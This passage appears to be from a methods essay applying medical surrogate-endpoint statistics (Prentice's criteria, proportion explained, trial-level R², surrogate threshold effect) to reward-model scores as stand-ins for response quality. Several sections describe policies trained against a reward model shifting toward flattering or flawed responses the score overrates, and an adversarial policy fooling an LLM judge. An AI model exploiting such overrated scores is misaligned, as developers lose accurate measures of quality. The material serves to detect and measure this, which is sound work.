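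Evidence about how well a score predicts an outcome can mislead if the labels are poor. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, tested a score computed from the first 50 characters of each answer. They measured agreement by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 0.184 higher against a proxy label read from the same 50 characters than against whether the answer was correct. When the score and label both used 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. Weon and Kang describe Prentice's conditions as the counterpart of this problem for treatment effects.

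In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also cite Prentice and call ratings of how an AI agent worked on a task surrogates in the clinical sense. They had language models rate 1,255 attempts by coding agents to write a test for a software bug, then checked each test against a correct fix that neither the agent nor the judge had seen. Adding ratings from a judge with 32 billion parameters to the visible result and the cost raised the AUC for predicting success by 0.050. The gains from four smaller judges were indistinguishable from zero. This is a stricter form of the prediction criterion, since S must add information about T beyond what is already known. Testing for full capture would require checking whether the agent's identity adds information about T once S is known. The attempts came from agents of three sizes, so the same data could in principle show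 whether larger agents succeed more often than smaller ones at equal ratings.

### What full capture requires across all policies

Full capture cannot hold for every possible pair of policies if two responses to the same prompt have the same score but different quality. Suppose a and b are two such responses to a prompt x. One policy always answers x with a, another always answers it with b, and the two behave identically on all other prompts. Switching between these policies affects T but not S, so the pair violates both full capture and Prentice's definition.

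The only way to exclude all such pairs is for no two responses to the same prompt to share a score and differ in quality. In other words, true quality must be a function of the score:

quality(x, y) = g(x, r(x, y)) for some function g.

The prompt appears in g because the scores for each prompt have an arbitrary offset. Conversely, if such a function exists, the prompt and the score together determine the quality of a response, and knowing which policy wrote it adds no information about quality. When quality is uncertain, for example because readers differ, the same argument applies to its distribution.

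A reward model that correctly ordered every possible pair of responses of unequal quality would meet this condition, since no two such responses could share a score. Perfect accuracy on a sample of pairs is a much weaker result, because an unsampled pair a and b could still differ in quality and share a score, and the trained policy may produce such a pair.

No real reward model is likely to meet the condition, because it has to summarize everything that makes a response good or bad in a single number. A correct but curt answer and a polished answer with a small error can easily get the same score.

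### A surrogate for which treatments?

Prentice required the surrogate to capture the full effect only of the treatments under comparison, and he thought it impractical to look for one that could replace T for every treatment. Blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for coronary heart disease when a trial compares drugs that lower blood pressure, but they are unlikely to work for cholesterol drugs. Smoking histories might serve when a trial compares educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent the cancer directly, since such drugs could work without anyone smoking less.

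The condition is hard to meet even within one family of treatments. Prentice's main example is screening for breast cancer, with the diagnosis of an advanced cancer as S and death from breast cancer as T. Among women without that diagnosis, the death rate must be the same whether or not they were offered screening, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal. The death rate must also be the same in both groups among women with the diagnosis, which requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would include cancers that screening catches early enough to treat. Prentice thought a definition that met both requirements could probably be used for other mammography programmes.

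Prentice was nonetheless "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in his strict sense. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which produced important differences between its groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. One possible reason, he suggested, is that lowering a risk factor may take a long time to produce its full benefit and may never undo the harm from earlier years. Two people with the same cholesterol reading today could then face different risks.

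A reward model's score can therefore be a valid surrogate for some policy changes but not for others. Suppose responses that score 5 are either careful, with a quality of 7, or flattering, with a quality of 4. Under the starting policy, 90 percent of them are careful, so their average quality is 6.7. A new policy that keeps this 90-to-10 mix at every score satisfies full capture, even though responses with the same score differ in quality. If the mix instead shifts to half and half, the average quality of responses that score 5 falls to 5.5. The reward model and its held-out accuracy on the starting policy's responses are the same in both cases.

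### Full capture under ideal optimization

For the policies that optimization aims at in theory, the mix does not shift at all. If responses a and b have the same score r, the ideal reweighting multiplies both reference probabilities by the same factor, so their relative frequency under the new policy π is

π(a | x) / π(b | x) = π_ref(a | x) · e^(r/τ) / (π_ref(b | x) · e^(r/τ)) = π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x).

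Because the multipliers cancel, the new policy has the same mix of responses at each score as the reference policy, and so the same average quality. Best-of-n selection also has this property, because it chooses among responses by their scores alone. In both cases, full capture holds exactly for each prompt, however bad the reward model is. This result follows from the optimization formulas, not from the medical literature.

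Full capture does not make the optimization safe. In the earlier example, a rare flaw scores 2 points above everything else and ends up in about three quarters of the output. If the other responses all share one score, full capture holds, because a response with the high score is flawed whichever policy wrote it. The score also predicts quality, but in the wrong direction, because the high score marks the worse responses. In the binary formula, q₁ − q₀ is negative, so raising the share of high scores lowers quality. This satisfies even Prentice's definition, since the change in S correctly indicates that T has changed. Doctors can usually tell from experience whether a high value of a surrogate is good or bad, but a developer has to establish this for the top of the score range, where the starting policy provides few examples.

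Real training also departs from the ideal because it adjusts parameters that all prompts share. A behavior that raises the score on some prompts can therefore spread to others where it doesn't raise the score. This can change the mix of responses at a given score, and the score can then fail to capture the whole effect of training.

A developer could test for this. For each prompt, they would sample many responses from the starting policy, pick one whose score matches that of the trained policy's response, and ask people which of the two is better. If the score captures the whole effect, neither policy should win more than half the time on average. If the trained policy wins only 45 percent of these matched comparisons, some of its gain in score is spurious. As in the macular degeneration trial, the test needs a large sample. Detecting a difference of that size with 80 percent probability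 takes nearly 800 comparisons, and a test on 50 would usually miss it.

### The surrogate index

Economists face a similar problem when a policy's effects take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes, such as early earnings and employment, into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They first use a dataset that contains both S and T to estimate

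μ(S, X) = E[T | S, X],

the average of T among people with given short-term outcomes S and background characteristics X. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then compute it for everyone in an experiment where T is not yet available, and take the difference in its average between the treated and control groups as the estimated effect on T.

Suppose a reward model scores responses 0, 1 or 2, and the starting policy's responses have an average rated quality of 4 at score 0, 6 at score 1 and 7 at score 2. Half of its responses score 0, 40 percent score 1 and 10 percent score 2, so their average quality is 5.1. The trained policy's shares are 20, 50 and 30 percent, so its predicted quality is 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.9, a gain of 0.8. The index converts scores into quality before averaging, which avoids the error of comparing average scores when each one-point increase doesn't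 add the same amount of quality.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Treatment must be as good as random given X, which an experiment ensures. Full capture must hold given S and X. The relationship between T and (S, X) must also be the same in the estimation dataset as in the experiment, which is called comparability. Using many short-term outcomes makes full capture more plausible, because a treatment has fewer ways to affect T without affecting any of them.

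Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California that had nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the long-term effect on average employment, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than those from the long-term data. The smaller errors are the same phenomenon as the threefold gain in information about mortality and rest on the same assumption. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) later compared the index with direct measurement after two months in 200 Netflix experiments. When the index showed a significant improvement, the two-month result also did 79 percent of the time. The index found 65 percent of the improvements that the two-month results showed.

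The usual argument for full capture in medicine and economics is that the treatment works through S, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that full capture can fail even when S carries the entire effect, if S and T share an unmeasured cause. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) adds that predicting T from S gives a sound surrogate when the treatment affects S, S affects T, and there are no other links, but generally gives biased estimates when S and T have a common cause.

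A reward score lies entirely outside the favourable case, because the score does not make a response good. The policy produces a response, and the response's content determines both its score (S) and its quality (T), so S and T have a common cause and the treatment acts on that cause directly. A doctor can defend blood pressure as a surrogate by arguing that high pressure damages arteries, but a reward score can be defended only with empirical evidence that score and quality keep the same relationship when the policy changes.

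### Testing the mean residual for each policy

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan collect this kind of evidence for language-model judges. They estimate a function f(S, X) that converts a judge's score into expected quality, using responses from a base policy for which they also have T. For a new policy, the residual is T − f(S, X), the difference between a response's actual quality and the quality that its score predicts. Averaging over the new policy's responses gives an exact identity:

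average T − average f(S, X) = average residual.

The new policy's predicted quality is therefore correct on average exactly when its mean residual is zero. To test this, they obtain T for a sample of the new policy's responses, and they recommend using about 50 to 200. If the mean residual differs significantly from zero, they advise refitting f with data from that policy or not reporting its absolute quality.

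This condition is weaker than full capture, since the mean residual can be zero even if f scores some responses too high and others too low by the same total. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of the score when such errors matter. The weaker condition does guarantee a correct average for the policy in question, which is usually the number a developer wants.

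Their experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt:

- a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt
- a clone of it that differed only in its random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B
- an adversarial policy instructed to give poor and confusing answers

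GPT-4.1-nano served as the judge. The true endpoint, which the paper calls the oracle, was GPT-5's rating from 0 to 100, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The experiment used no human ratings, so the results show whether a cheap model's scores can stand in for an expensive model's.

The clone, the larger model and the modified prompt all passed the test. The adversarial policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 (p < 0.001), so the converted scores overstated its quality by almost a third of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan say that this error did not change the policy's rank, because its corrected value of about 0.48 was still well below the others' values of about 0.75. That claim is hard to reconcile with the figures, because adding the 0.31 back to 0.48 gives an uncorrected value of 0.79, which would have put the worst policy first.

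A separate experiment on code generation showed a subtler failure, in which GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs (mean residual −0.065, p = 0.006). Developers of reward models could face a similar problem, because reward models slightly favour text from their own base model's family.

Converting the scores improved the estimates of quality more than the ranking of policies. Raw judge scores ranked 90.9 percent of policy pairs correctly, and the recommended method raised this to 94.4 percent. With the adversarial policy excluded, the 95 percent confidence intervals built from raw scores never contained the true value, while the recommended intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

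Passing the residual test calls for the same caution as a non-significant result for full capture. Suppose people rate some of the trained policy's responses in the small example above and the average quality is 5.5, where the index predicted 5.9. The mean residual is −0.4, so half of the predicted gain of 0.8 is missing. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 1.5, a sample of 100 ratings gives a margin of about 0.29 either way, and the policy fails. A sample of 50, at the low end of the recommended range, gives a margin of 0.42, and the same policy passes. Reporting the mean residual with its confidence interval is therefore more informative than reporting a pass, and it also shows the developer how much of the apparent improvement could be an error in the score.

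None of the five policies had been trained against the judge. They differed in size, prompt and random seed, so the three passes are little evidence about a policy whose training rewarded whatever the judge overrates. Such a policy also tends to produce scores outside the range for which f has data. The simplest version of f never falls as the score rises and is flat beyond the highest labelled score, so it cannot represent a region where higher scores go with lower quality. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5 percent of a policy's scores lie outside the labelled range, and they advise against reporting absolute quality until someone has labelled responses there. During training against a reward model, a developer would have to repeat the labelling as the policy changes, since a mean residual of zero at one checkpoint does not guarantee the same at the next.

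## The proportion of a treatment effect explained by the surrogate

A non-significant test cannot show that a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect, so Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the effect it captures. They fit two regressions to the same trial. The first estimates the effect of treatment on T, and the second estimates it again among patients with the same value of S. The proportion explained is

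PE = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect).

PE is 1 if the treatment effect disappears among patients with equal values of S, as full capture requires, and 0 if adjusting for S leaves the effect unchanged. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only when the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for PE is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75. Unlike the significance test, this standard is harder to meet with a small trial, because the interval is wider.

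Freedman and colleagues' own example shows how hard the standard is to meet. In a trial of 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol, 168 of 1,918 on placebo and 130 of 1,888 on the drug cholestyramine had a heart attack or died of heart disease after the first year. The log odds ratio was −0.261. Comparing men with similar cholesterol levels shrank it to −0.131, so PE was 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91.

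They also explained why PE might stay below 1 even for a surrogate that captures the whole treatment effect. Cholesterol varies from day to day, so men with equal readings may have different usual levels, and adjusting for one reading accounts for only part of the drug's effect. Reward scores largely avoid this problem because a fixed reward model gives the same response the same score each time.

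### The interval in the macular degeneration trial

In the macular degeneration trial, adjusting for vision at six months reduced interferon's log odds ratio for vision loss at one year from 0.66 to 0.36, so PE was 0.45. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate a 95 percent interval from −0.30 to 4.35, so the surrogate could explain none of the effect or all of it. With ten times as many patients (1,900) and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.75, and an investigator could conclude that S explains only part of the effect.

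The interval is wide because PE divides by the treatment effect on T. When that effect is uncertain and could be close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the effect be at least four times its standard error, and in the macular degeneration trial it was only about 2.2 times. They also calculated how often a trial would succeed if the surrogate truly explained the whole effect:

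| Treatment effect on T, in standard errors | Chance of showing PE above 0.5 | Chance of showing PE above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 92% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 8 | Nearly 100% | 73% |

These figures assume a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, and lower correlations give lower chances. Buyse and Molenberghs object that investigators who have already measured the effect on T so precisely hardly need a surrogate for that treatment.

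PE also depends on how the investigator expresses the treatment effect. Freedman and colleagues point out that the same data can give a PE of 0.5 for log odds and 0.73 for excess odds, which is the odds ratio minus one. In the macular degeneration data, PE is 0.45 for log odds and 0.53 for excess odds. In a linear regression, the effect falls from 16.2 to 5.6 percentage points after adjustment, and PE is 0.66. With the same 190 patients, the surrogate would therefore miss a threshold of 0.5 on the log odds scale and pass it on the other two, even before we allow for sampling error.

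### Why PE mixes two quantities

Buyse and Molenberghs explain PE's behaviour with a model for normally distributed endpoints. They rescale S and T so that each has a standard deviation of 1 within each treatment group:

S = μ_S + αZ + ε_S

T = μ_T + βZ + ε_T

Here α is the treatment effect on S, β is the treatment effect on T, and ρ is the correlation between the two error terms. This correlation is the individual-level association. If one patient's S is 1 unit higher than another's in the same group, we expect T to be ρ units higher. The expected value of T given both S and Z is then

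E(T | S, Z) = constant + ρS + (β − ρα)Z.

The adjusted effect is the coefficient of Z, β − ρα. Substituting it into the definition gives

PE = 1 − (β − ρα)/β = ρα/β = ρ / RE, where RE = β/α.

RE is the relative effect, the treatment effect on T divided by the treatment effect on S. PE therefore depends on both the correlation between S and T in individual patients (ρ) and the treatment's relative effect (RE). A surrogate that predicts individual outcomes well, with a correlation of 0.9, has a PE of 0.5 if the relative effect is 1.8. A surrogate that predicts them poorly, with a correlation of 0.3, has the same PE if the relative effect is 0.6.

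PE exceeds 1 when ρ is positive and the relative effect is positive but smaller than ρ. Suppose ρ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Based on the differences between patients in the same group, we would expect T to rise by 0.45 when S rises by 0.5. The treatment raises T by only 0.3, so the adjusted effect is −0.15 and PE is 1.5. PE is negative when ρ is positive but the treatment moves S and T in opposite directions. Even when the correlation is perfect, PE is 1 only if the relative effect is also 1.

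Buyse and Molenberghs therefore recommend reporting the two components separately. In the macular degeneration trial, with effects measured as log odds ratios, the relative effect was 0.94 (interval 0.20 to 3.15). The adjusted odds ratio between S and T, which measures the individual-level association, was 18.53 (interval 8.86 to 38.77). The trial clearly showed the association but provided little information about how large an effect on T to expect from a given effect on S. Ten times the data would narrow the interval for the relative effect to between 0.73 and 1.20.

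This also helps explain why PE was only 0.45 when interferon affected S and T almost equally. If the relative effect is close to 1, PE is close to ρ, so PE mainly reflects how well S predicts T for individual patients. The formula is exact only for normal endpoints, but the same reasoning applies roughly to binary ones.

Held-out accuracy corresponds to ρ and contains no information about the relative effect, so a developer who knows only the accuracy cannot calculate PE or even determine its sign.

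### Causal versions

Because the original PE compares coefficients from two regressions, its value depends on the form of those regressions. Wang and Taylor (2002), in *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained*, proposed an alternative, which *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* sets out in terms of potential outcomes. Write T(1) for the outcome a patient would have with the treatment and T(0) for the outcome without it, and define S(1) and S(0) in the same way. The total effect Δ is the average of T(1) − T(0). The residual effect Δ_S is the average of the same difference among patients whose surrogate the treatment would leave unchanged, with each value of S weighted by its frequency in the control group. Then

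PE = 1 − Δ_S / Δ.

PE defined this way does not depend on a regression model, but it is still a ratio, so it is undefined when Δ is zero and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) gives three conditions that keep it within that range: S is positively related to T, treatment raises S, and the residual effect is not negative. Interpreting PE as the share of the effect that passes through S requires further assumptions. *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials*, which uses a related measure, relies on independence assumptions about a patient's results under both treatments, which cannot be observed together in any trial.

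*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) extends the PE to endpoints that doctors measure repeatedly, and notes that researchers still often treat a PE above 0.5 or 0.75 as a sign of a strong surrogate.

### PE during a training run

PE can be applied to a reward model by analogy, with quality ratings as T. The adjustment has to compare responses to the same prompt, because the scores have a different offset for each prompt.

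Suppose that for two responses by the same policy to the same prompt, one extra point of score goes with 0.4 extra points of quality on average. This slope replaces ρ when the endpoints keep their original units, so PE = 0.4α/β. The table compares the starting policy with five checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) from an invented training run. The slope stays at 0.4 throughout.

| Checkpoint | Gain in score (α) | Gain in quality (β) | Quality gain at equal score (β − 0.4α) | PE | Relative effect |
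|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 6.00 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −4.00 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

At the first checkpoint, PE has its intended meaning, and the rise in score accounts for two thirds of the gain in quality. By the third, quality has fallen back almost to where it started, and PE is 6, which is too large to be a proportion. Between the third and fourth checkpoints, β passes through zero and PE is undefined. The fifth policy is much worse than the fourth, yet its PE is closer to the normal range because the larger loss of quality makes the denominator larger in magnitude.

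PE can be 1 even when training makes the policy worse. In the earlier example of a rare flaw that the reward model overrates, full capture holds, so the score explains all of the harmful effect. When the score rises and quality falls, PE can therefore be −4, −1 or 1, depending on how score and quality are related within each policy.

The relative effect is easier to interpret. It falls steadily through the table and turns negative when quality drops below its starting level. It is also easier to estimate for a reward model than for a drug, because its denominator is the effect on S, which training usually makes large. A developer can measure that effect precisely by scoring thousands of responses without human labels. In the macular degeneration trial, the effect on S was only about 2.4 standard errors from zero.

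But a large effect on S makes PE harder to estimate. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, point out that a close association between treatment and surrogate makes the numerator of PE highly variable. If nearly all the trained policy's responses score higher than the starting policy's, there are few responses with equal scores to compare, and the adjusted effect depends on extrapolation.

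### Comparing two policies on the same prompt

Another weakness of comparing patients with equal values of S is that their risks of death could differ for reasons unrelated to the drug, even in a randomized trial. A patient with ten extra heartbeats an hour on flecainide might have had 60 without it, while a patient with ten on placebo may have a healthier heart.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin addressed this weakness with a criterion called principal surrogacy. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision-making* that Frangakis and Rubin required comparing the two treatments in the same set of individuals. Frangakis and Rubin group patients by the pair S(0) and S(1), the surrogate values each patient would have under the two treatments. S is a principal surrogate if, for every value s, treatment has no effect on T among patients with S(0) = S(1) = s. Treatment can therefore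 affect T only where it also affects S, a requirement called causal necessity. Frangakis and Rubin also required S to predict T well in a future study that measures only S.

Investigators cannot form these groups directly, because a trial reveals only one of each patient's two surrogate values. They have to infer the other from assumptions. The same difficulty affects a related measure, the individual causal association, which is the association between each patient's treatment effect on S and the same patient's treatment effect on T. *Evaluation of six months sputum culture conversion as a surrogate endpoint* applies this measure to tuberculosis.

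Developers of language models can get much closer to observing both, because the two policies can answer the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a model can also answer a question repeatedly and independently, whereas doctors cannot undo a treatment to obtain another sample. If we treat the prompt as the patient, the effects on prompt i are

ΔS_i = trained policy's average score on prompt i − starting policy's average score on prompt i

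ΔT_i = trained policy's average quality on prompt i − starting policy's average quality on prompt i.

To check causal necessity, a developer can look at the prompts where the average score did not change and ask whether quality changed anyway.

Suppose that on 60 of 100 prompts the score rises by 2 and quality by 1.5, while on the other 40 the score stays the same and quality falls by 0.5. On average, the score rises by 1.2 and quality by 0.7. These averages hide the loss of quality on 40 percent of prompts, which the paired results show. If the loss is the same at every score level, Δ_S is −0.5 and the causal PE is 1 + 0.5/0.7, or about 1.7. Pairing thus makes the residual effect observable, but PE can still exceed 1, so it is not a proportion.

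Pairing also makes the average effects more precise, because it removes differences between prompts. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example that shows how large these differences can be:

S = Z + cX + noise, T = −Z + cX + noise.

X is a background characteristic that is 1 for half the units and 0 for the rest, and the noise terms are independent with a standard deviation of 1. With c = 10, the correlation between S and T is 0.94, even though treatment raises S by 1 and lowers T by 1 for everyone. In the reward-model case, X could mark easy prompts, on which any policy gets high scores and gives good answers. A developer who gave each policy a different random set of 100 prompts would estimate the effect on T with a margin of error of about 1.4, too wide to detect the harm. If both policies got the same 100 prompts, X would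 cancel and the margin would be about 0.3.

The gain is smaller when the policies find different prompts difficult. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance between the two models' expected results on each question, where n is the number of questions. If those results have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 and no random variation between repeated answers, the variance falls by half. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which does not follow from his formula.)

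### Sampling noise and the cost of labels

ΔS_i and ΔT_i are each estimated from a limited number of responses, so both contain sampling noise, which can make the score look like a valid surrogate when it isn't. Suppose a developer compares a policy with an exact copy of itself, drawing one response from each per prompt. On some prompts the copy happens to give a better response, which also tends to get a higher score. Across prompts, ΔS_i and ΔT_i then have the same correlation as score and quality have among responses to a single prompt. Because the two policies are identical, the paired design has only measured the individual-level association again.

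Averaging more responses per prompt makes these chance differences smaller but doesn't change their correlation. A developer can remove this correlation by computing ΔS_i from one set of responses and ΔT_i from another. The expected correlation is then zero if the policies are identical, and if they differ, the remaining noise weakens the observed relationship.

Repeated responses cannot replace a large and varied set of prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a base model with three trained models on 200 prompts, with eight responses from each model to each prompt. It shows that more responses per prompt reduce the noise from generating text but not the variation across prompts, so the comparison still has to group responses by prompt. In an example from Miller with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, four answers per question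 instead of one halve the variance of a model's average score, and adding more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

Pairing and repeated answers work well together when grading is cheap. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Pairing alone lowers this to 8, and adding repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's measurements all come from tests of correctness, where a program can grade any number of answers. Human ratings of helpfulness are likely to be noisier, and each one costs money.

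To estimate the average effect on quality from a fixed number of human ratings, a developer should rate one response from each policy on as many prompts as possible, since each new prompt reduces both kinds of noise. To find prompts where quality changed but the score did not, they need several ratings per prompt. Suppose the trained policy is better by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the difference between two single ratings on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 2. For the estimated improvement to be four times its standard error, as Freedman and colleagues recommend, the developer needs 256 prompts and 512 ratings. Rating eight responses from each policy on the same prompts takes 4,096 ratings. If the true improvement is only 0.1 points, even the design with one response per policy takes 12,800.

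That is affordable for one comparison, and much cheaper than a clinical trial. But the result is a single relative effect for one pair of policies, however many prompts the developer uses. Buyse and Molenberghs warn that the relative effect may change with the size of the effect on S, and that applying it to a new treatment assumes the relationship stays the same. In the invented training run, the relative effect falls from 0.60 to −0.40, so a developer who measured it at the first checkpoint and applied it to the fifth would predict a gain of 3 points in quality where there was a loss of 2.

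## Trial-level surrogacy across many interventions

Investigators need many trials that measured both endpoints to find out whether a relative effect carries over from one treatment to another. They can then check whether trials with larger effects on S also had larger effects on T. Trial-level surrogacy is the strength of this relationship. The equivalent evidence for a reward model is a collection of policy changes whose effects on both the score and quality have been measured.

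### The two-level model

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, extended the model for normally distributed endpoints from one trial to many. For patient j in trial i,

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij.

Each trial now has its own treatment effects, α_i on S and β_i on T. The second level of the model describes how these effects vary around their averages:

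α_i = α + a_i, β_i = β + b_i.

The error terms ε_S and ε_T can be correlated across patients, and the deviations a and b can be correlated across trials. Squaring the two correlations gives one measure for each level:

R²_indiv = corr(ε_S, ε_T)²

R²_trial = corr(a, b)².

R²_indiv is the square of the individual-level association ρ. R²_trial is the share of the variation in treatment effects on T that the effects on S account for. (A fuller version also uses the control group's average of S as a predictor.)

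Buyse and colleagues apply the model to four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, which compared two chemotherapy combinations. S was the logarithm of the time until the cancer progressed, and T was the logarithm of survival time. In the two larger trials, the correlation between S and T after adjusting for treatment was 0.944, so R²_indiv was about 0.89. The relative effect was 0.65, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.95. A treatment that raised S by 0.4 would be expected to raise T by 0.26, but they point out that this prediction relies on a line through the origin and a single data point.

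Four trials were too few to estimate the trial-level association, however many patients they had. Buyse and colleagues therefore treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units with between 2 and 274 patients each. This adds variety in patients and medical practice, but every unit still compares the same two treatments. A developer could likewise split one comparison of two policies into 50 topics. The result would show whether score and quality change together across topics for that policy change, but it would provide little evidence about a different policy change.

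### Predicting the effect on the true endpoint

Kidney failure can take decades to develop, so kidney disease trials often measure how fast the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reviews analyses of 66 randomized trials. Treatment effects on the rate of filtration loss over three years predicted effects on serious kidney outcomes with an R²_trial of 0.97 (interval 0.82 to 1.00). A treatment that slows the yearly loss by 0.75 units is predicted to lower the hazard of those outcomes by 23 percent, and one that doesn't affect filtration loss is predicted to have almost no effect on them.

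Most surrogates predict less well, and the scatter around the line then matters as much as its slope. Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect (STE) to account for both. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, define it as the smallest treatment effect on S that predicts a non-zero effect on T. Suppose past trials follow the line β = 0.5α, and their true effects scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95 percent prediction interval for a new treatment is 0.5α ± 0.39, which excludes zero only when α is above 0.78, so the STE is 0.78. If the scatter were half as large, the STE would be 0.39. Uncertainty about the line, or about the new treatment's effect on S, raises the threshold.

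Sofeu and Rondeau recount a criticism of R²_trial by the statistician Mitchell Gail and his colleagues, that no real surrogate reaches a value of 1 and it is unclear what lower value would be good enough. The STE instead tells doctors how large an effect on S has to be to predict an effect on T. Gail and his colleagues also noted that a bigger trial can always make a direct estimate of the effect on T more precise, but enrolling more patients in a new trial doesn't remove the scatter in a prediction from S. The STE includes this scatter in the threshold but doesn't remove the limit.

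### A strong and a weak surrogate in cancer

*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) describes surrogates for overall survival in two cancers. In colon cancer treated with drugs after surgery, the surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Across 15 randomized trials, R²_trial was 0.9. Part of this agreement arises because a death counts as an event for both endpoints.

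In breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery, the surrogate is pathological complete response, which means no cancer is found in the tissue the surgeon removes. Across 12 trials, its R²_trial with survival was only 0.24. One possible reason is that survival depends on small deposits of cancer elsewhere in the body, which the removed tissue doesn't reveal. US regulators nonetheless approved pertuzumab for use before surgery based on complete responses. A later trial that gave the drug after surgery found a very small gain in disease-free survival and no difference in overall survival.

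IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefit of medical treatments, has published cut-offs for R, the correlation between treatment effects on S and T. It considers a surrogate valid if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for R is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72). Accounts of the lower cut-off differ. Kemp and Prasad report that IQWiG considers lack of validity proven if the upper end of the interval is at most 0.7, and treats anything in between as unclear. Weir and Taylor quote a 2011 IQWiG summary in which a surrogate is rejected if the lower end is at most 0.7. A surrogate with an interval from 0.5 to 0.95 would be unclear under the first rule and invalid under the second. Kemp and Prasad's version makes more sense statistically, because a wide interval shows that the data are sparse, not that the surrogate is poor.

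An effect larger than the STE can also support a surrogate that IQWiG has not accepted as validated. Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful, and Taylor and colleagues report that agencies in other countries have not agreed on a minimum.

Many surrogates in use would not meet these standards. Kemp and Prasad cite a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival in cancer, of which 15 had an R of at least 0.85 and 34 had an R of 0.7 or less. The review used the estimates of R, which is more lenient than using the ends of their intervals. Of 55 cancer drug approvals that US regulators based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, 36 had no trial-level study of the surrogate.

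Researchers also sometimes declare a surrogate valid without the necessary evidence. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, reviewed 91 studies of the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. Of the 47 that judged it a good surrogate, 15 reported no figures to support that conclusion. Three of those 15 had data from only one trial.

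### Levels of evidence

Health technology assessment agencies advise public and private insurers on which treatments to pay for. Many of them use the Ciani framework, which has three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The last column of the table adds an analogue for reward models.

| Level | Evidence | Usual measures | For a reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Treatment effects on S and T go together across randomized trials | R²_trial, STE | Score and quality gains go together across many policy changes |
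| 2 | S and T go together across individuals | Correlation | Held-out accuracy |
| 3 (weakest) | A biological reason to expect a link | None | The developer trained the score on human preferences |

Raising held-out accuracy from 75 to 95 percent strengthens the level 2 evidence but does not turn it into level 1 evidence. Weir and Taylor quote similar technical guidance on drugs, written for NICE, England's health technology assessment agency, under which patient-level association alone is insufficient, especially when it comes from a single trial.

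To count as level 1, the trials should also match in disease, stage of treatment, drug class and comparison treatment. Taylor and colleagues illustrate why with LDL cholesterol. It is a valid surrogate for deaths from heart disease when the treatment is a statin, but it appears to predict them less well for fibrates, another class of drug that changes blood fats.

### Baker's five criteria for a new treatment

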